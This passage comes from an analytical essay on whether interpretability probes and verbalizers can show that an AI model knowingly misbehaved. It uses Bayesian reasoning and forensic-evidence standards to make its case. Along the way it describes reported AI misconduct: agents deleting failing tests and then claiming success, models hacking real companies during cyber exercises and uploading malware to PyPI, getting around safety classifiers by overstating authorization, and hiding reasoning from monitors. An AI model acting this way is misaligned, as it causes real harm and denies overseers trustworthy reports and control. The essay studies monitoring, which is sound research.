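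Anthropic used comparison cases for other purposes. It used ordinary coding sessions to check its measure of whether the model suspected a test. It also compared the strength of emotion directions just before destructive actions with their strength just before the model stopped to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia were weaker before the destructive actions. If guilt followed the same pattern, guilt alerts would be more common before the model stopped to think than before it acted destructively. But this comparison doesn't separate destructive actions that the model thought were wrong from those it thought were allowed.

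### Choosing striking episodes

Anthropic presents its examples from the training screen as a few of many. It also observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use and describes only some of them. Choosing a few striking examples is a normal way to illustrate a method, but it provides little evidence of how often alerts are right.

Suppose a probe can't tell knowing from unknowing misbehavior and fires on 30% of both. In the invented population of 100 knowing and 400 unknowing cases, it produces 150 alerts on misbehavior, of which 30 (20%) are for knowing cases. A developer could still pick five alerts in which the feature's label fits the action perfectly. Readers would find those five about as convincing as five from an excellent probe, because the label fits equally well whether or not the model knew the action was wrong.

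Choosing the examples with the highest scores could raise the probability, if higher scores are stronger evidence. Choosing transcripts in which the model wrote about avoiding suspicion would certainly raise it, but the added evidence would come from what the model wrote rather than from the alerts. To find out how good the alerts are, Anthropic would have to report on all of them or on a random sample.

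Researchers investigating a single transcript can also look through all the active features and report whichever seem relevant. Suppose an autoencoder has 200 features with incriminating labels, and each is active somewhere in 1% of innocent transcripts, independently of the others. At least one would then be active in 87% of innocent transcripts. Anthropic's screening is less exposed to this problem because Anthropic chose most of the concepts in advance. For the detailed case studies, a reader would want to know which incriminating features were inactive, but Anthropic mentions this only occasionally.

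Anthropic's later report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), did not use activations to select which misbehavior to study. It concerns hacking exercises in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic analyzed one of the nine transcripts in depth and also covered the other eight. The rate of misbehavior in that setting was therefore 21%, but this alone doesn't show in how many of the nine runs the model knew it was misbehaving.

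### Finding transcripts to read

These objections don't count much against using alerts to find transcripts worth reading. The alert on the emptied files was useful even if the model felt nothing like guilt, because it led Anthropic to a broken training scenario. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the pipeline found, but never used the activations directly as a training signal. This avoids rewarding the model for misbehaving in ways that keep the features inactive.

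Alerts can also point to things a reader would miss. Anyone comparing files could have noticed the deleted test, but the transcript contained nothing about the model's apparent concern with grading. Researchers can test for that concern, even if some details in the verbalizer's output are fabricated.

Anthropic separately had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate how concerning they were. It doesn't report how many serious problems the features caught that the summaries had missed, which would measure what the features add. Its stated conclusion about the pipeline is only that the examples are evidence that such methods can be useful for monitoring training. The episodes support that conclusion far better than they support the one about awareness.

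### Later system cards and incident reports

Anthropic made a broader claim about awareness in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the summary, it says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic had qualified the claim about awareness with "often" in the April card, but did not qualify it in this sentence.

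A month later, Anthropic made nearly the opposite inference about other incidents, in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Based on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic said in a July 30 report that they appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor doubted this claim and asked whether Anthropic had examined the activations.

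In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what the model had written. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not.

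This time Anthropic did analyze activations. The analyses "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. Anthropic relied more on experiments in which it changed the evidence in the transcript and reran the model.

The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 shows why even a perfect probe for the belief "this target is real" would not settle whether the model knew it was doing wrong. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's. Acting on that assumption was reckless, but it doesn't mean the model thought the attack was forbidden.

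The same report gives a reason to monitor activations. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Written reasoning may also become a less reliable check on alerts. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

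That card's summary also mentions rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. As with the deleted test, the model may have lied about its permission or misunderstood it, and the rate doesn't show which.

Outside review has not provided an independent test of activation evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic has since agreed to a broader investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, in which METR will have access to transcripts and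 employees.

Google and Reflection AI have reported false-positive rates for probes that detect cyberattacks by users, where people can label many test cases by reading them. The summaries of Anthropic's later system cards and of its September incident report give no comparable rates for alerts about what a model knew.

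## How much do further checks add, and what may then be claimed?

In most of its case studies, Anthropic compared the active features with the verbalizer's descriptions and the model's own words rather than relying on a single alert. Agreement among these sources makes the episodes more convincing, but it adds less if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

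At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, one alert from the invented probe, which has a likelihood ratio of 95, gives a probability of 8.7%. If a second probe with the same error rates also fires, and the two ratios can be multiplied, the odds become 95 × 95 to 999, or 9,025 to 999, which is a probability of 90%.

Bayes' rule allows this only under a condition. Write *A*₁ and *A*₂ for the two alerts and *K* for knowing misbehavior. The exact formula is

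posterior odds = prior odds × [P(*A*₁ | *K*) / P(*A*₁ | not *K*)] × [P(*A*₂ | *K* and *A*₁) / P(*A*₂ | not *K* and *A*₁)]

The last factor is the second probe's likelihood ratio among transcripts that the first probe flagged. It equals the ordinary ratio of 95 if the two probes' alerts are independent given the truth. Independence here means that, among transcripts with knowing misbehavior, the second probe fires equally often whether or not the first one did, and the same holds among the other transcripts.

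Of the 100,000 transcripts, the first probe flags 95 that contain knowing misbehavior and 999 that don't. The next table shows how much an alert from the second probe adds, depending on how many of their mistakes the two probes share.

| How the second probe's alerts overlap with the first's | Both fire, correctly | Both fire, wrongly | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the truth | 90 | 10 | 90% |
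| Repeats about a third of the false alerts | 90 | 316 | 22% |
| Identical alerts | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the second probe can still have a false-positive rate of 1% over all transcripts, and a developer who tested it separately would correctly report a likelihood ratio of 95. But once the first probe has raised an alert, an alert from the second multiplies the odds by only 3.

Two probes on the same activations will usually be closer to the lower rows. If a warning in a file or a run of failed attempts has pushed the activations toward one "wrongdoing" direction, it has probably also pushed them toward a direction that another researcher trained on similar examples. Probing a neighboring layer adds little, because each layer's activations are largely a modified copy of the previous layer's.

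Even probes with no shared fault can tend to misfire on the same transcripts when the innocent transcripts are of different kinds. In the invented population with honest mistakes, a probe fires on 90% of knowing misbehavior, 30% of unknowing misbehavior and 1% of harmless work. If two such probes are independent within each kind, both fire on 81 knowing cases, 36 unknowing ones and about 10 harmless transcripts, which gives a posterior of 64%. Squaring the overall likelihood ratio of 81 would give 87%. That figure is too high because the first alert removes 99% of the harmless work but only 70% of the honest mistakes, so honest mistakes make up a larger share of the innocent transcripts left for the second probe.

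A check that finds nothing is also evidence. If the second probe in the first example were independent and did not fire, the probability would fall from 8.7% to about 0.5%. A reviewer who runs five checks and reports only the two that supported the alert omits most of the evidence.

### A cheap probe followed by a costlier reader

A second check that reads text is more likely to make different mistakes from the probe. McKenzie and colleagues combined their probe for high-stakes conversations with language models that read and judged the conversations. The probe needed about a millionth as much computation as the language models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, while the probe caught 43%.

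Adding a reader helped even when the reader alone was worse than the probe, which suggests that they made different kinds of errors. For example, the probe flagged a message from someone who had picked up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and wondered whether this was wrong. When the researchers deleted the word "emergency", the probe stopped flagging the message. A competent reader would probably not make that mistake.

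The combination also saved computation. When one fine-tuned reader read only the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain, and the probe scored the rest, the results were as good as when the reader read all of them. No combination beat the strongest reader alone.

These results don't transfer directly to a search for rare misconduct. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores nearest the median for a further check, then averaged the two scores. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median roughly separated those conversations from the rest. If only one transcript in 1,000 contained misconduct, nearly all those near the median would be harmless, and a monitoring team would have to send the highest-scoring transcripts for the further check instead.

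They also report AUROC for the combinations, which doesn't show how often the reader errs on conversations that the probe has flagged. Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios, 43 and 55, would give a posterior of 70% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the reader flagged 10% of the harmless conversations that the probe had already flagged, instead of 1%, the posterior would be 19%. Flagged transcripts are unusual by construction, and whatever made them unusual may also mislead the reader.

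A developer therefore has to measure the second check's error rates on transcripts that the first check has flagged. If the probe fires on 30% of honest mistakes, the developer has to stage about 330 of them to test the reader on 100 flagged ones. Requiring both alerts also misses more real cases. At the 1% settings, the probe and the best reader would both flag only 24% of high-stakes conversations if the two are independent.

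### Can activations hold more than the text?

Gao gives an argument that seems to leave no room for probes at all. Let *O* be everything the model has read so far, including its own earlier output, and let *A* be its activations. A fixed model computes *A* from *O* by a fixed calculation, so *A* = *f*(*O*). Any rule for raising an alert from *A* can be rewritten as a rule about *O*, which first computes *f*(*O*) and then applies the original rule. Once *O* is known, the activations therefore hold no further information about any outcome *Y*. In the notation of information theory,

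*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

A reader with unlimited ability who could see all of *O* would do at least as well as the best possible probe.

The unlimited reader can work through the model's entire calculation, which no human reviewer can do. Similarly, the product of two very large prime numbers determines both of them, but someone who sees only the product can't in practice work them out. Gao accepts that a probe can make information easier to extract and may need fewer examples or less computation than a text reader. The argument also assumes that the reader sees everything. If a reviewer has the agent's messages but not its system prompt, an alert may give them information they lack.

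Gao concludes that a probe's success doesn't establish that it has access to a hidden intention. I think the argument also shows why an alert is a poor substitute for a second, independent source of evidence.

 The probe and a text reader examine the same evidence with different weaknesses, whereas a witness would have seen something else.

### Written reasoning and self-report

After an alert, a reviewer usually checks the agent's written reasoning first. If the agent wrote just before the deletion that it wasn't allowed to remove the file but that nobody would notice, that would probably be stronger evidence than the alert. But as with the leaked answer, the probe may be responding to that sentence. The reviewer can check the score from just before the agent wrote it. If the score was already high, the alert adds some evidence beyond the sentence itself.

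Reading a model's responses can also reveal what internal methods miss. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and has the means to blackmail the engineer. The model wrote in its responses that this looked like a test more often than the verbalizer's output indicated. The main reason seems to be that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the verbalizer to only 50 tokens of responses thousands of tokens long. Even next to the remarks, though, the verbalizer's descriptions contained no sign that the model suspected a test.

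Asking the model afterward is easy, but some models confess to things they never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the model may not answer honestly, and that it can draw conclusions from the whole transcript that it had not drawn when it acted. An agent that agrees that the deletion was wrong may have worked this out only from the question.

### Can a verbalizer confirm the alert?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what a verbalizer's descriptions claimed about the text that the model was reading. False claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. The descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and a claim was more often right when it recurred at several nearby tokens. These limits matter because a description can contain a whole thought, such as a worry about a penalty for deleting tests, which makes it look like the best confirmation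 available.

Anthropic treats repeated mention of a concept as solid evidence that the model represents it. That is reasonable, but ten mentions at neighboring tokens are much weaker evidence than ten independent readings, because the tokens share nearly all their context. The measured accuracy is for claims about the input text, so it can't be applied to claims about what the model believed.

Because of how it was trained, the verbalizer might also describe what a model deleting a test would plausibly worry about, whether or not this one did. Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the verbalizer learned to produce such guesses before its main training.

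*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A verbalizer that started from entirely implausible guesses reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a description is true, and a description may sound sensible largely because the initial guesses did.

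*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such methods reveal anything about a model beyond its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that only read the input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track the verbalizer's progress, so those tests can't settle the question.

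The researchers take hypotheses from the verbalizer and test them by other means. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers inferred that the model had noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own result.

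### The test case of evaluation awareness

Researchers have checked verbalizers most thoroughly on whether a model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test. The verbalizer's readings moved in the expected direction each time, though some differences were within noise. Developers could test a wrongness reading the same way, by varying how clearly an action is forbidden.

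The readings are relative, and the researchers warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests. With so few transcripts, the true rate of flags in ordinary work could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

Anthropic had a larger sample for Claude Mythos Preview, with 465 ordinary coding transcripts containing about 2,700 turns by the model. It found latent evaluation awareness (internal signs that the model thinks it is in a test) in seven turns, roughly 0.3%. In its staged behavioral audits, 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness, most of it unwritten. The difference is evidence that the verbalizer responds to something real. But the ratio of the two rates isn't a likelihood ratio for awareness, because nobody knows in which turns the model actually suspected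 a test. Anthropic also notes that false readings might be more common in real work with higher stakes, which is the kind of work the audits simulate.

Anthropic built a probe for the same concept by contrasting prompts that mention a test with prompts that don't. It found the probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's readings. Two good detectors of awareness should agree fairly often, so a weak correlation doesn't show that their errors are independent, which is the condition for multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose awareness is present in 7.6% of turns, and each detector flags 90% of those turns and 5% of the rest. Even if their errors were independent given the truth, their alerts would correlate at about 0.5. A much weaker correlation suggests that at least one of them measures awareness poorly.

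Anthropic presents four transcripts that the verbalizer flagged and the probe scored in its top 5%, and says that this agreement gave it more confidence in them. Agreement should add confidence if the probe is at all accurate. But if the verbalizer had flagged 200 transcripts, a random score would put about ten of them in its top 5%. A reader needs to know how often the two methods agreed and how often they would agree by chance.

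### Rerunning the episode

A reviewer can copy the transcript up to just before the deletion, change one fact, and let the agent continue from there many times. Anthropic did part of this when it cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and sampled new continuations.

In an invented example, a reviewer reruns the deletion task with the original prohibition and with a note that permits removing the file. The agent mentions the deletion in 18 of 20 final reports when it has permission and in 4 of 20 when it doesn't. The prohibition evidently affects what the agent discloses, which is hard to explain if the agent sees nothing wrong with deleting the file. If the agent had disclosed the deletion equally often in both conditions, the omission in the original report would be weak evidence of concealment.

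Reruns may be more useful for estimating the probe's false-positive rate in almost exactly the situation under investigation, which the reviewer can do by running the probe on the permitted deletions. If the probe fires on 15 of 20 permitted deletions, its likelihood ratio there is probably no more than about 1.3, even if it catches every case in which the model knew it was misbehaving. The added note may itself affect the score here too.

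Reruns measure how the model tends to behave in a situation, but they can't establish what it represented in the original run, particularly if it deletes the file in some continuations and not in others.

### What steering adds

Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model does. Anthropic tried it on the episode in which Mythos Preview searched a program's memory for login credentials. When researchers strongly amplified the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the search became much rarer, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. When they suppressed the feature, the search also became rarer, but because the model didn't consider searching memory and went on with the task by ordinary means.

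In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misconduct more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anthropic thinks that such features represent both the risky action and something negative about it. On this view, weak amplification primes the model for the action, and strong amplification triggers a refusal. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". However, the similarity is slight, with a cosine of only 0.13 for the top three.

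The experiment makes it much less likely that the feature is just a by-product of the text, but it doesn't show that the model knew it was misbehaving in the original episode. A model that refuses when the feature is very strong may have gone ahead in that episode because the feature was weaker and the action did not seem wrong. Or it may have registered the problem and continued anyway, which would have produced the same alert.

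Steering can also test whether a verbalizer's description is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The reward never appeared in its output, but it did appear in the verbalizer's. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, although the behavior was fragile and apparently didn't occur through the company's public interface.

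### How forensic scientists report a match

Forensic scientists have long had to report evidence of this kind without overclaiming. In its 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) asks experts to give the probability of their findings under each of at least two competing accounts, not the probability of the accounts themselves. If nobody can formulate an alternative account, experts should say that they can't assess the value of the findings.

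The alternative must fit the dispute. ENFSI warns experts not to pick the alternative that makes the likelihood ratio largest, which might be one such as "he has nothing to do with it". In one of its examples, examiners find a victim's DNA on the hands of a man accused of sexual assault, who says it came from innocent social contact. A huge likelihood ratio in favour of the DNA coming from the victim rather than a stranger would be irrelevant, because nobody disputes whose DNA it is. A reviewer who compares a deleted test with harmless chat makes the same mistake.

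In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) separates questions about where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether an offense took place. Experts should leave questions such as dishonesty or recklessness to the court. For a wrongness alert, the corresponding questions would be whether the activations represent wrongdoing, whether the model was applying that concept to its own action, and whether it knew it was misbehaving. An alert bears most directly on the first question.

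The guidance also distinguishes investigative opinions, which offer possible explanations for what an expert has found, from evaluative ones, which measure how strongly the findings support one account over another. Anthropic's case studies are mostly investigative, because they lack the rates needed to measure support.

DNA evidence also shows how one source of error can limit a likelihood ratio. Let *r* be the chance that an unrelated person's profile happens to match, and *e* the chance that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ. If the laboratory always reports true matches, then

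likelihood ratio = 1 / [*r* + *e* × (1 − *r*)]

With *r* at one in a billion and *e* at 1 in 1,000, the ratio is about 1,000, not the billion that the rarity of the profile alone would suggest. If the police found the suspect by searching a database and the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, the reported match would raise the odds that the sample came from the suspect only to about even.

Such errors have sent people to prison. In 1993, a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape after a laboratory reported a DNA match, although eleven witnesses had placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's and had misread the mixture. Later tests showed that the DNA was not his, and he left prison in 1997.

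With probes, the rate at which harmless text reaches a given score corresponds to *r*. A developer might find that only 1 in 100,000 harmless transcripts reaches a very high score. If 10% of honest mistakes after repeated failures also reach that score, the likelihood ratio in a case with repeated failures can't exceed 10.

### A model report of one alert

An incident report on the deleted test could follow the same rules. All the details and figures in this one are invented.

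The records show that the agent deleted a test file and then told the user that everything passed. They don't show whether the agent represented the deletion as wrong when it ran the command or believed that it was allowed. The wrongness probe, which the team had chosen before reading the transcript and whose threshold they had recalibrated for the current version of the model, fired on the command. Because the agent had already failed the test nine times, the team compared the alert with staged runs in which agents deleted a test after many failures. The probe fired in 90 of 100 runs in which separate checks indicated that the agent regarded the deletion as wrong (90%, 95% interval 83% to 94%). It also fired in 90 of 200 runs in which a false note had led the agent to think the test was obsolete (45%, 95% interval 38% to 52%). The alert is therefore about twice as likely if the agent regarded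 the deletion as wrong as it is if the agent believed it was allowed, though given the number of runs the ratio could plausibly be between 1.7 and 2.4. This ratio alone doesn't show that the agent probably regarded the deletion as wrong, because that also depends on how often this agent regards such deletions as wrong when it makes them, which nobody has measured. The table gives the result for several possible rates.

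| Share of such deletions that are knowing | Posterior if the ratio is 1.7 | Posterior if the ratio is 2 | Posterior if the ratio is 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 30% | 33% | 38% |
| 50% | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| 75% | 84% | 86% | 88% |

> Two other probes, which the team had chosen in advance to detect deception and concealment, did not fire. The team has not measured how often they fire in the staged runs, so it gives no weight to the fact that they did not fire here. The agent did not mention in its written reasoning whether it was allowed to delete the file. The alert is weak evidence that the agent regarded the deletion as wrong. The team recommends rerunning the episode with and without permission to delete the file, and will revise this assessment if the results warrant it.

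The posterior depends far more on the base rate than on the uncertainty in the ratio. Changing the base rate (down a column) moves the posterior by more than 70 percentage points, while changing the ratio (along a row) moves it by at most 8. A reviewer who has no base rate can still report the ratio, and readers who know more about the agent can apply their own base rate.

The intervals account only for sampling error in the staged runs, not for the possibility that staged mistakes differ from real ones. ENFSI advises experts to try other probabilities when they are unsure of their own. If the probe fired on 75% of real honest deletions instead of 45%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and a 20% base rate would give a probability of 23% instead of 33%.

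A report can also give a range from the start. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* includes sample wording in which the fibers found at a scene support one account 10 to 100 times more strongly than another.

### Opening a review and saying that the model knew

A team should read a flagged transcript if the expected benefit outweighs the time it takes. Suppose reading one takes an hour, and catching a case of knowing misbehavior saves 50 hours of later work. Reading is then worthwhile whenever the probability of such a case is above 1 in 50, or 2%. The screening alert, at 8.7%, is well above this threshold, and so is the alert in the model report, at 33% with a 20% base rate.

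At 33%, though, the sentence "the model knew" would be false in two of every three such cases. To reach 95%, the team would need further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 38. Three more checks with a ratio of 3 each would raise the probability only to 93%, even if they were independent given whether the model knew. The team would need a fourth, and few teams have four checks that don't share errors.

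The two explanations also require different fixes, so a team that records the wrong explanation could spend months on the wrong problem. If the agent knew it shouldn't delete the test, its developers may need to change how they train it, but if it misread the rule, they may only need to write a clearer one.

Mistaken entries can also distort later estimates. In the invented population of 500 cases of misbehavior, the probe fires on 210, but only 90 of those cases are knowing. If reviewers logged all 210 as knowing, a base rate later taken from the log would be 42% instead of the true 20%. Reviewers using that rate would think the next alert with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised the probability of knowing misbehavior to 68%, when the correct figure is 43%.
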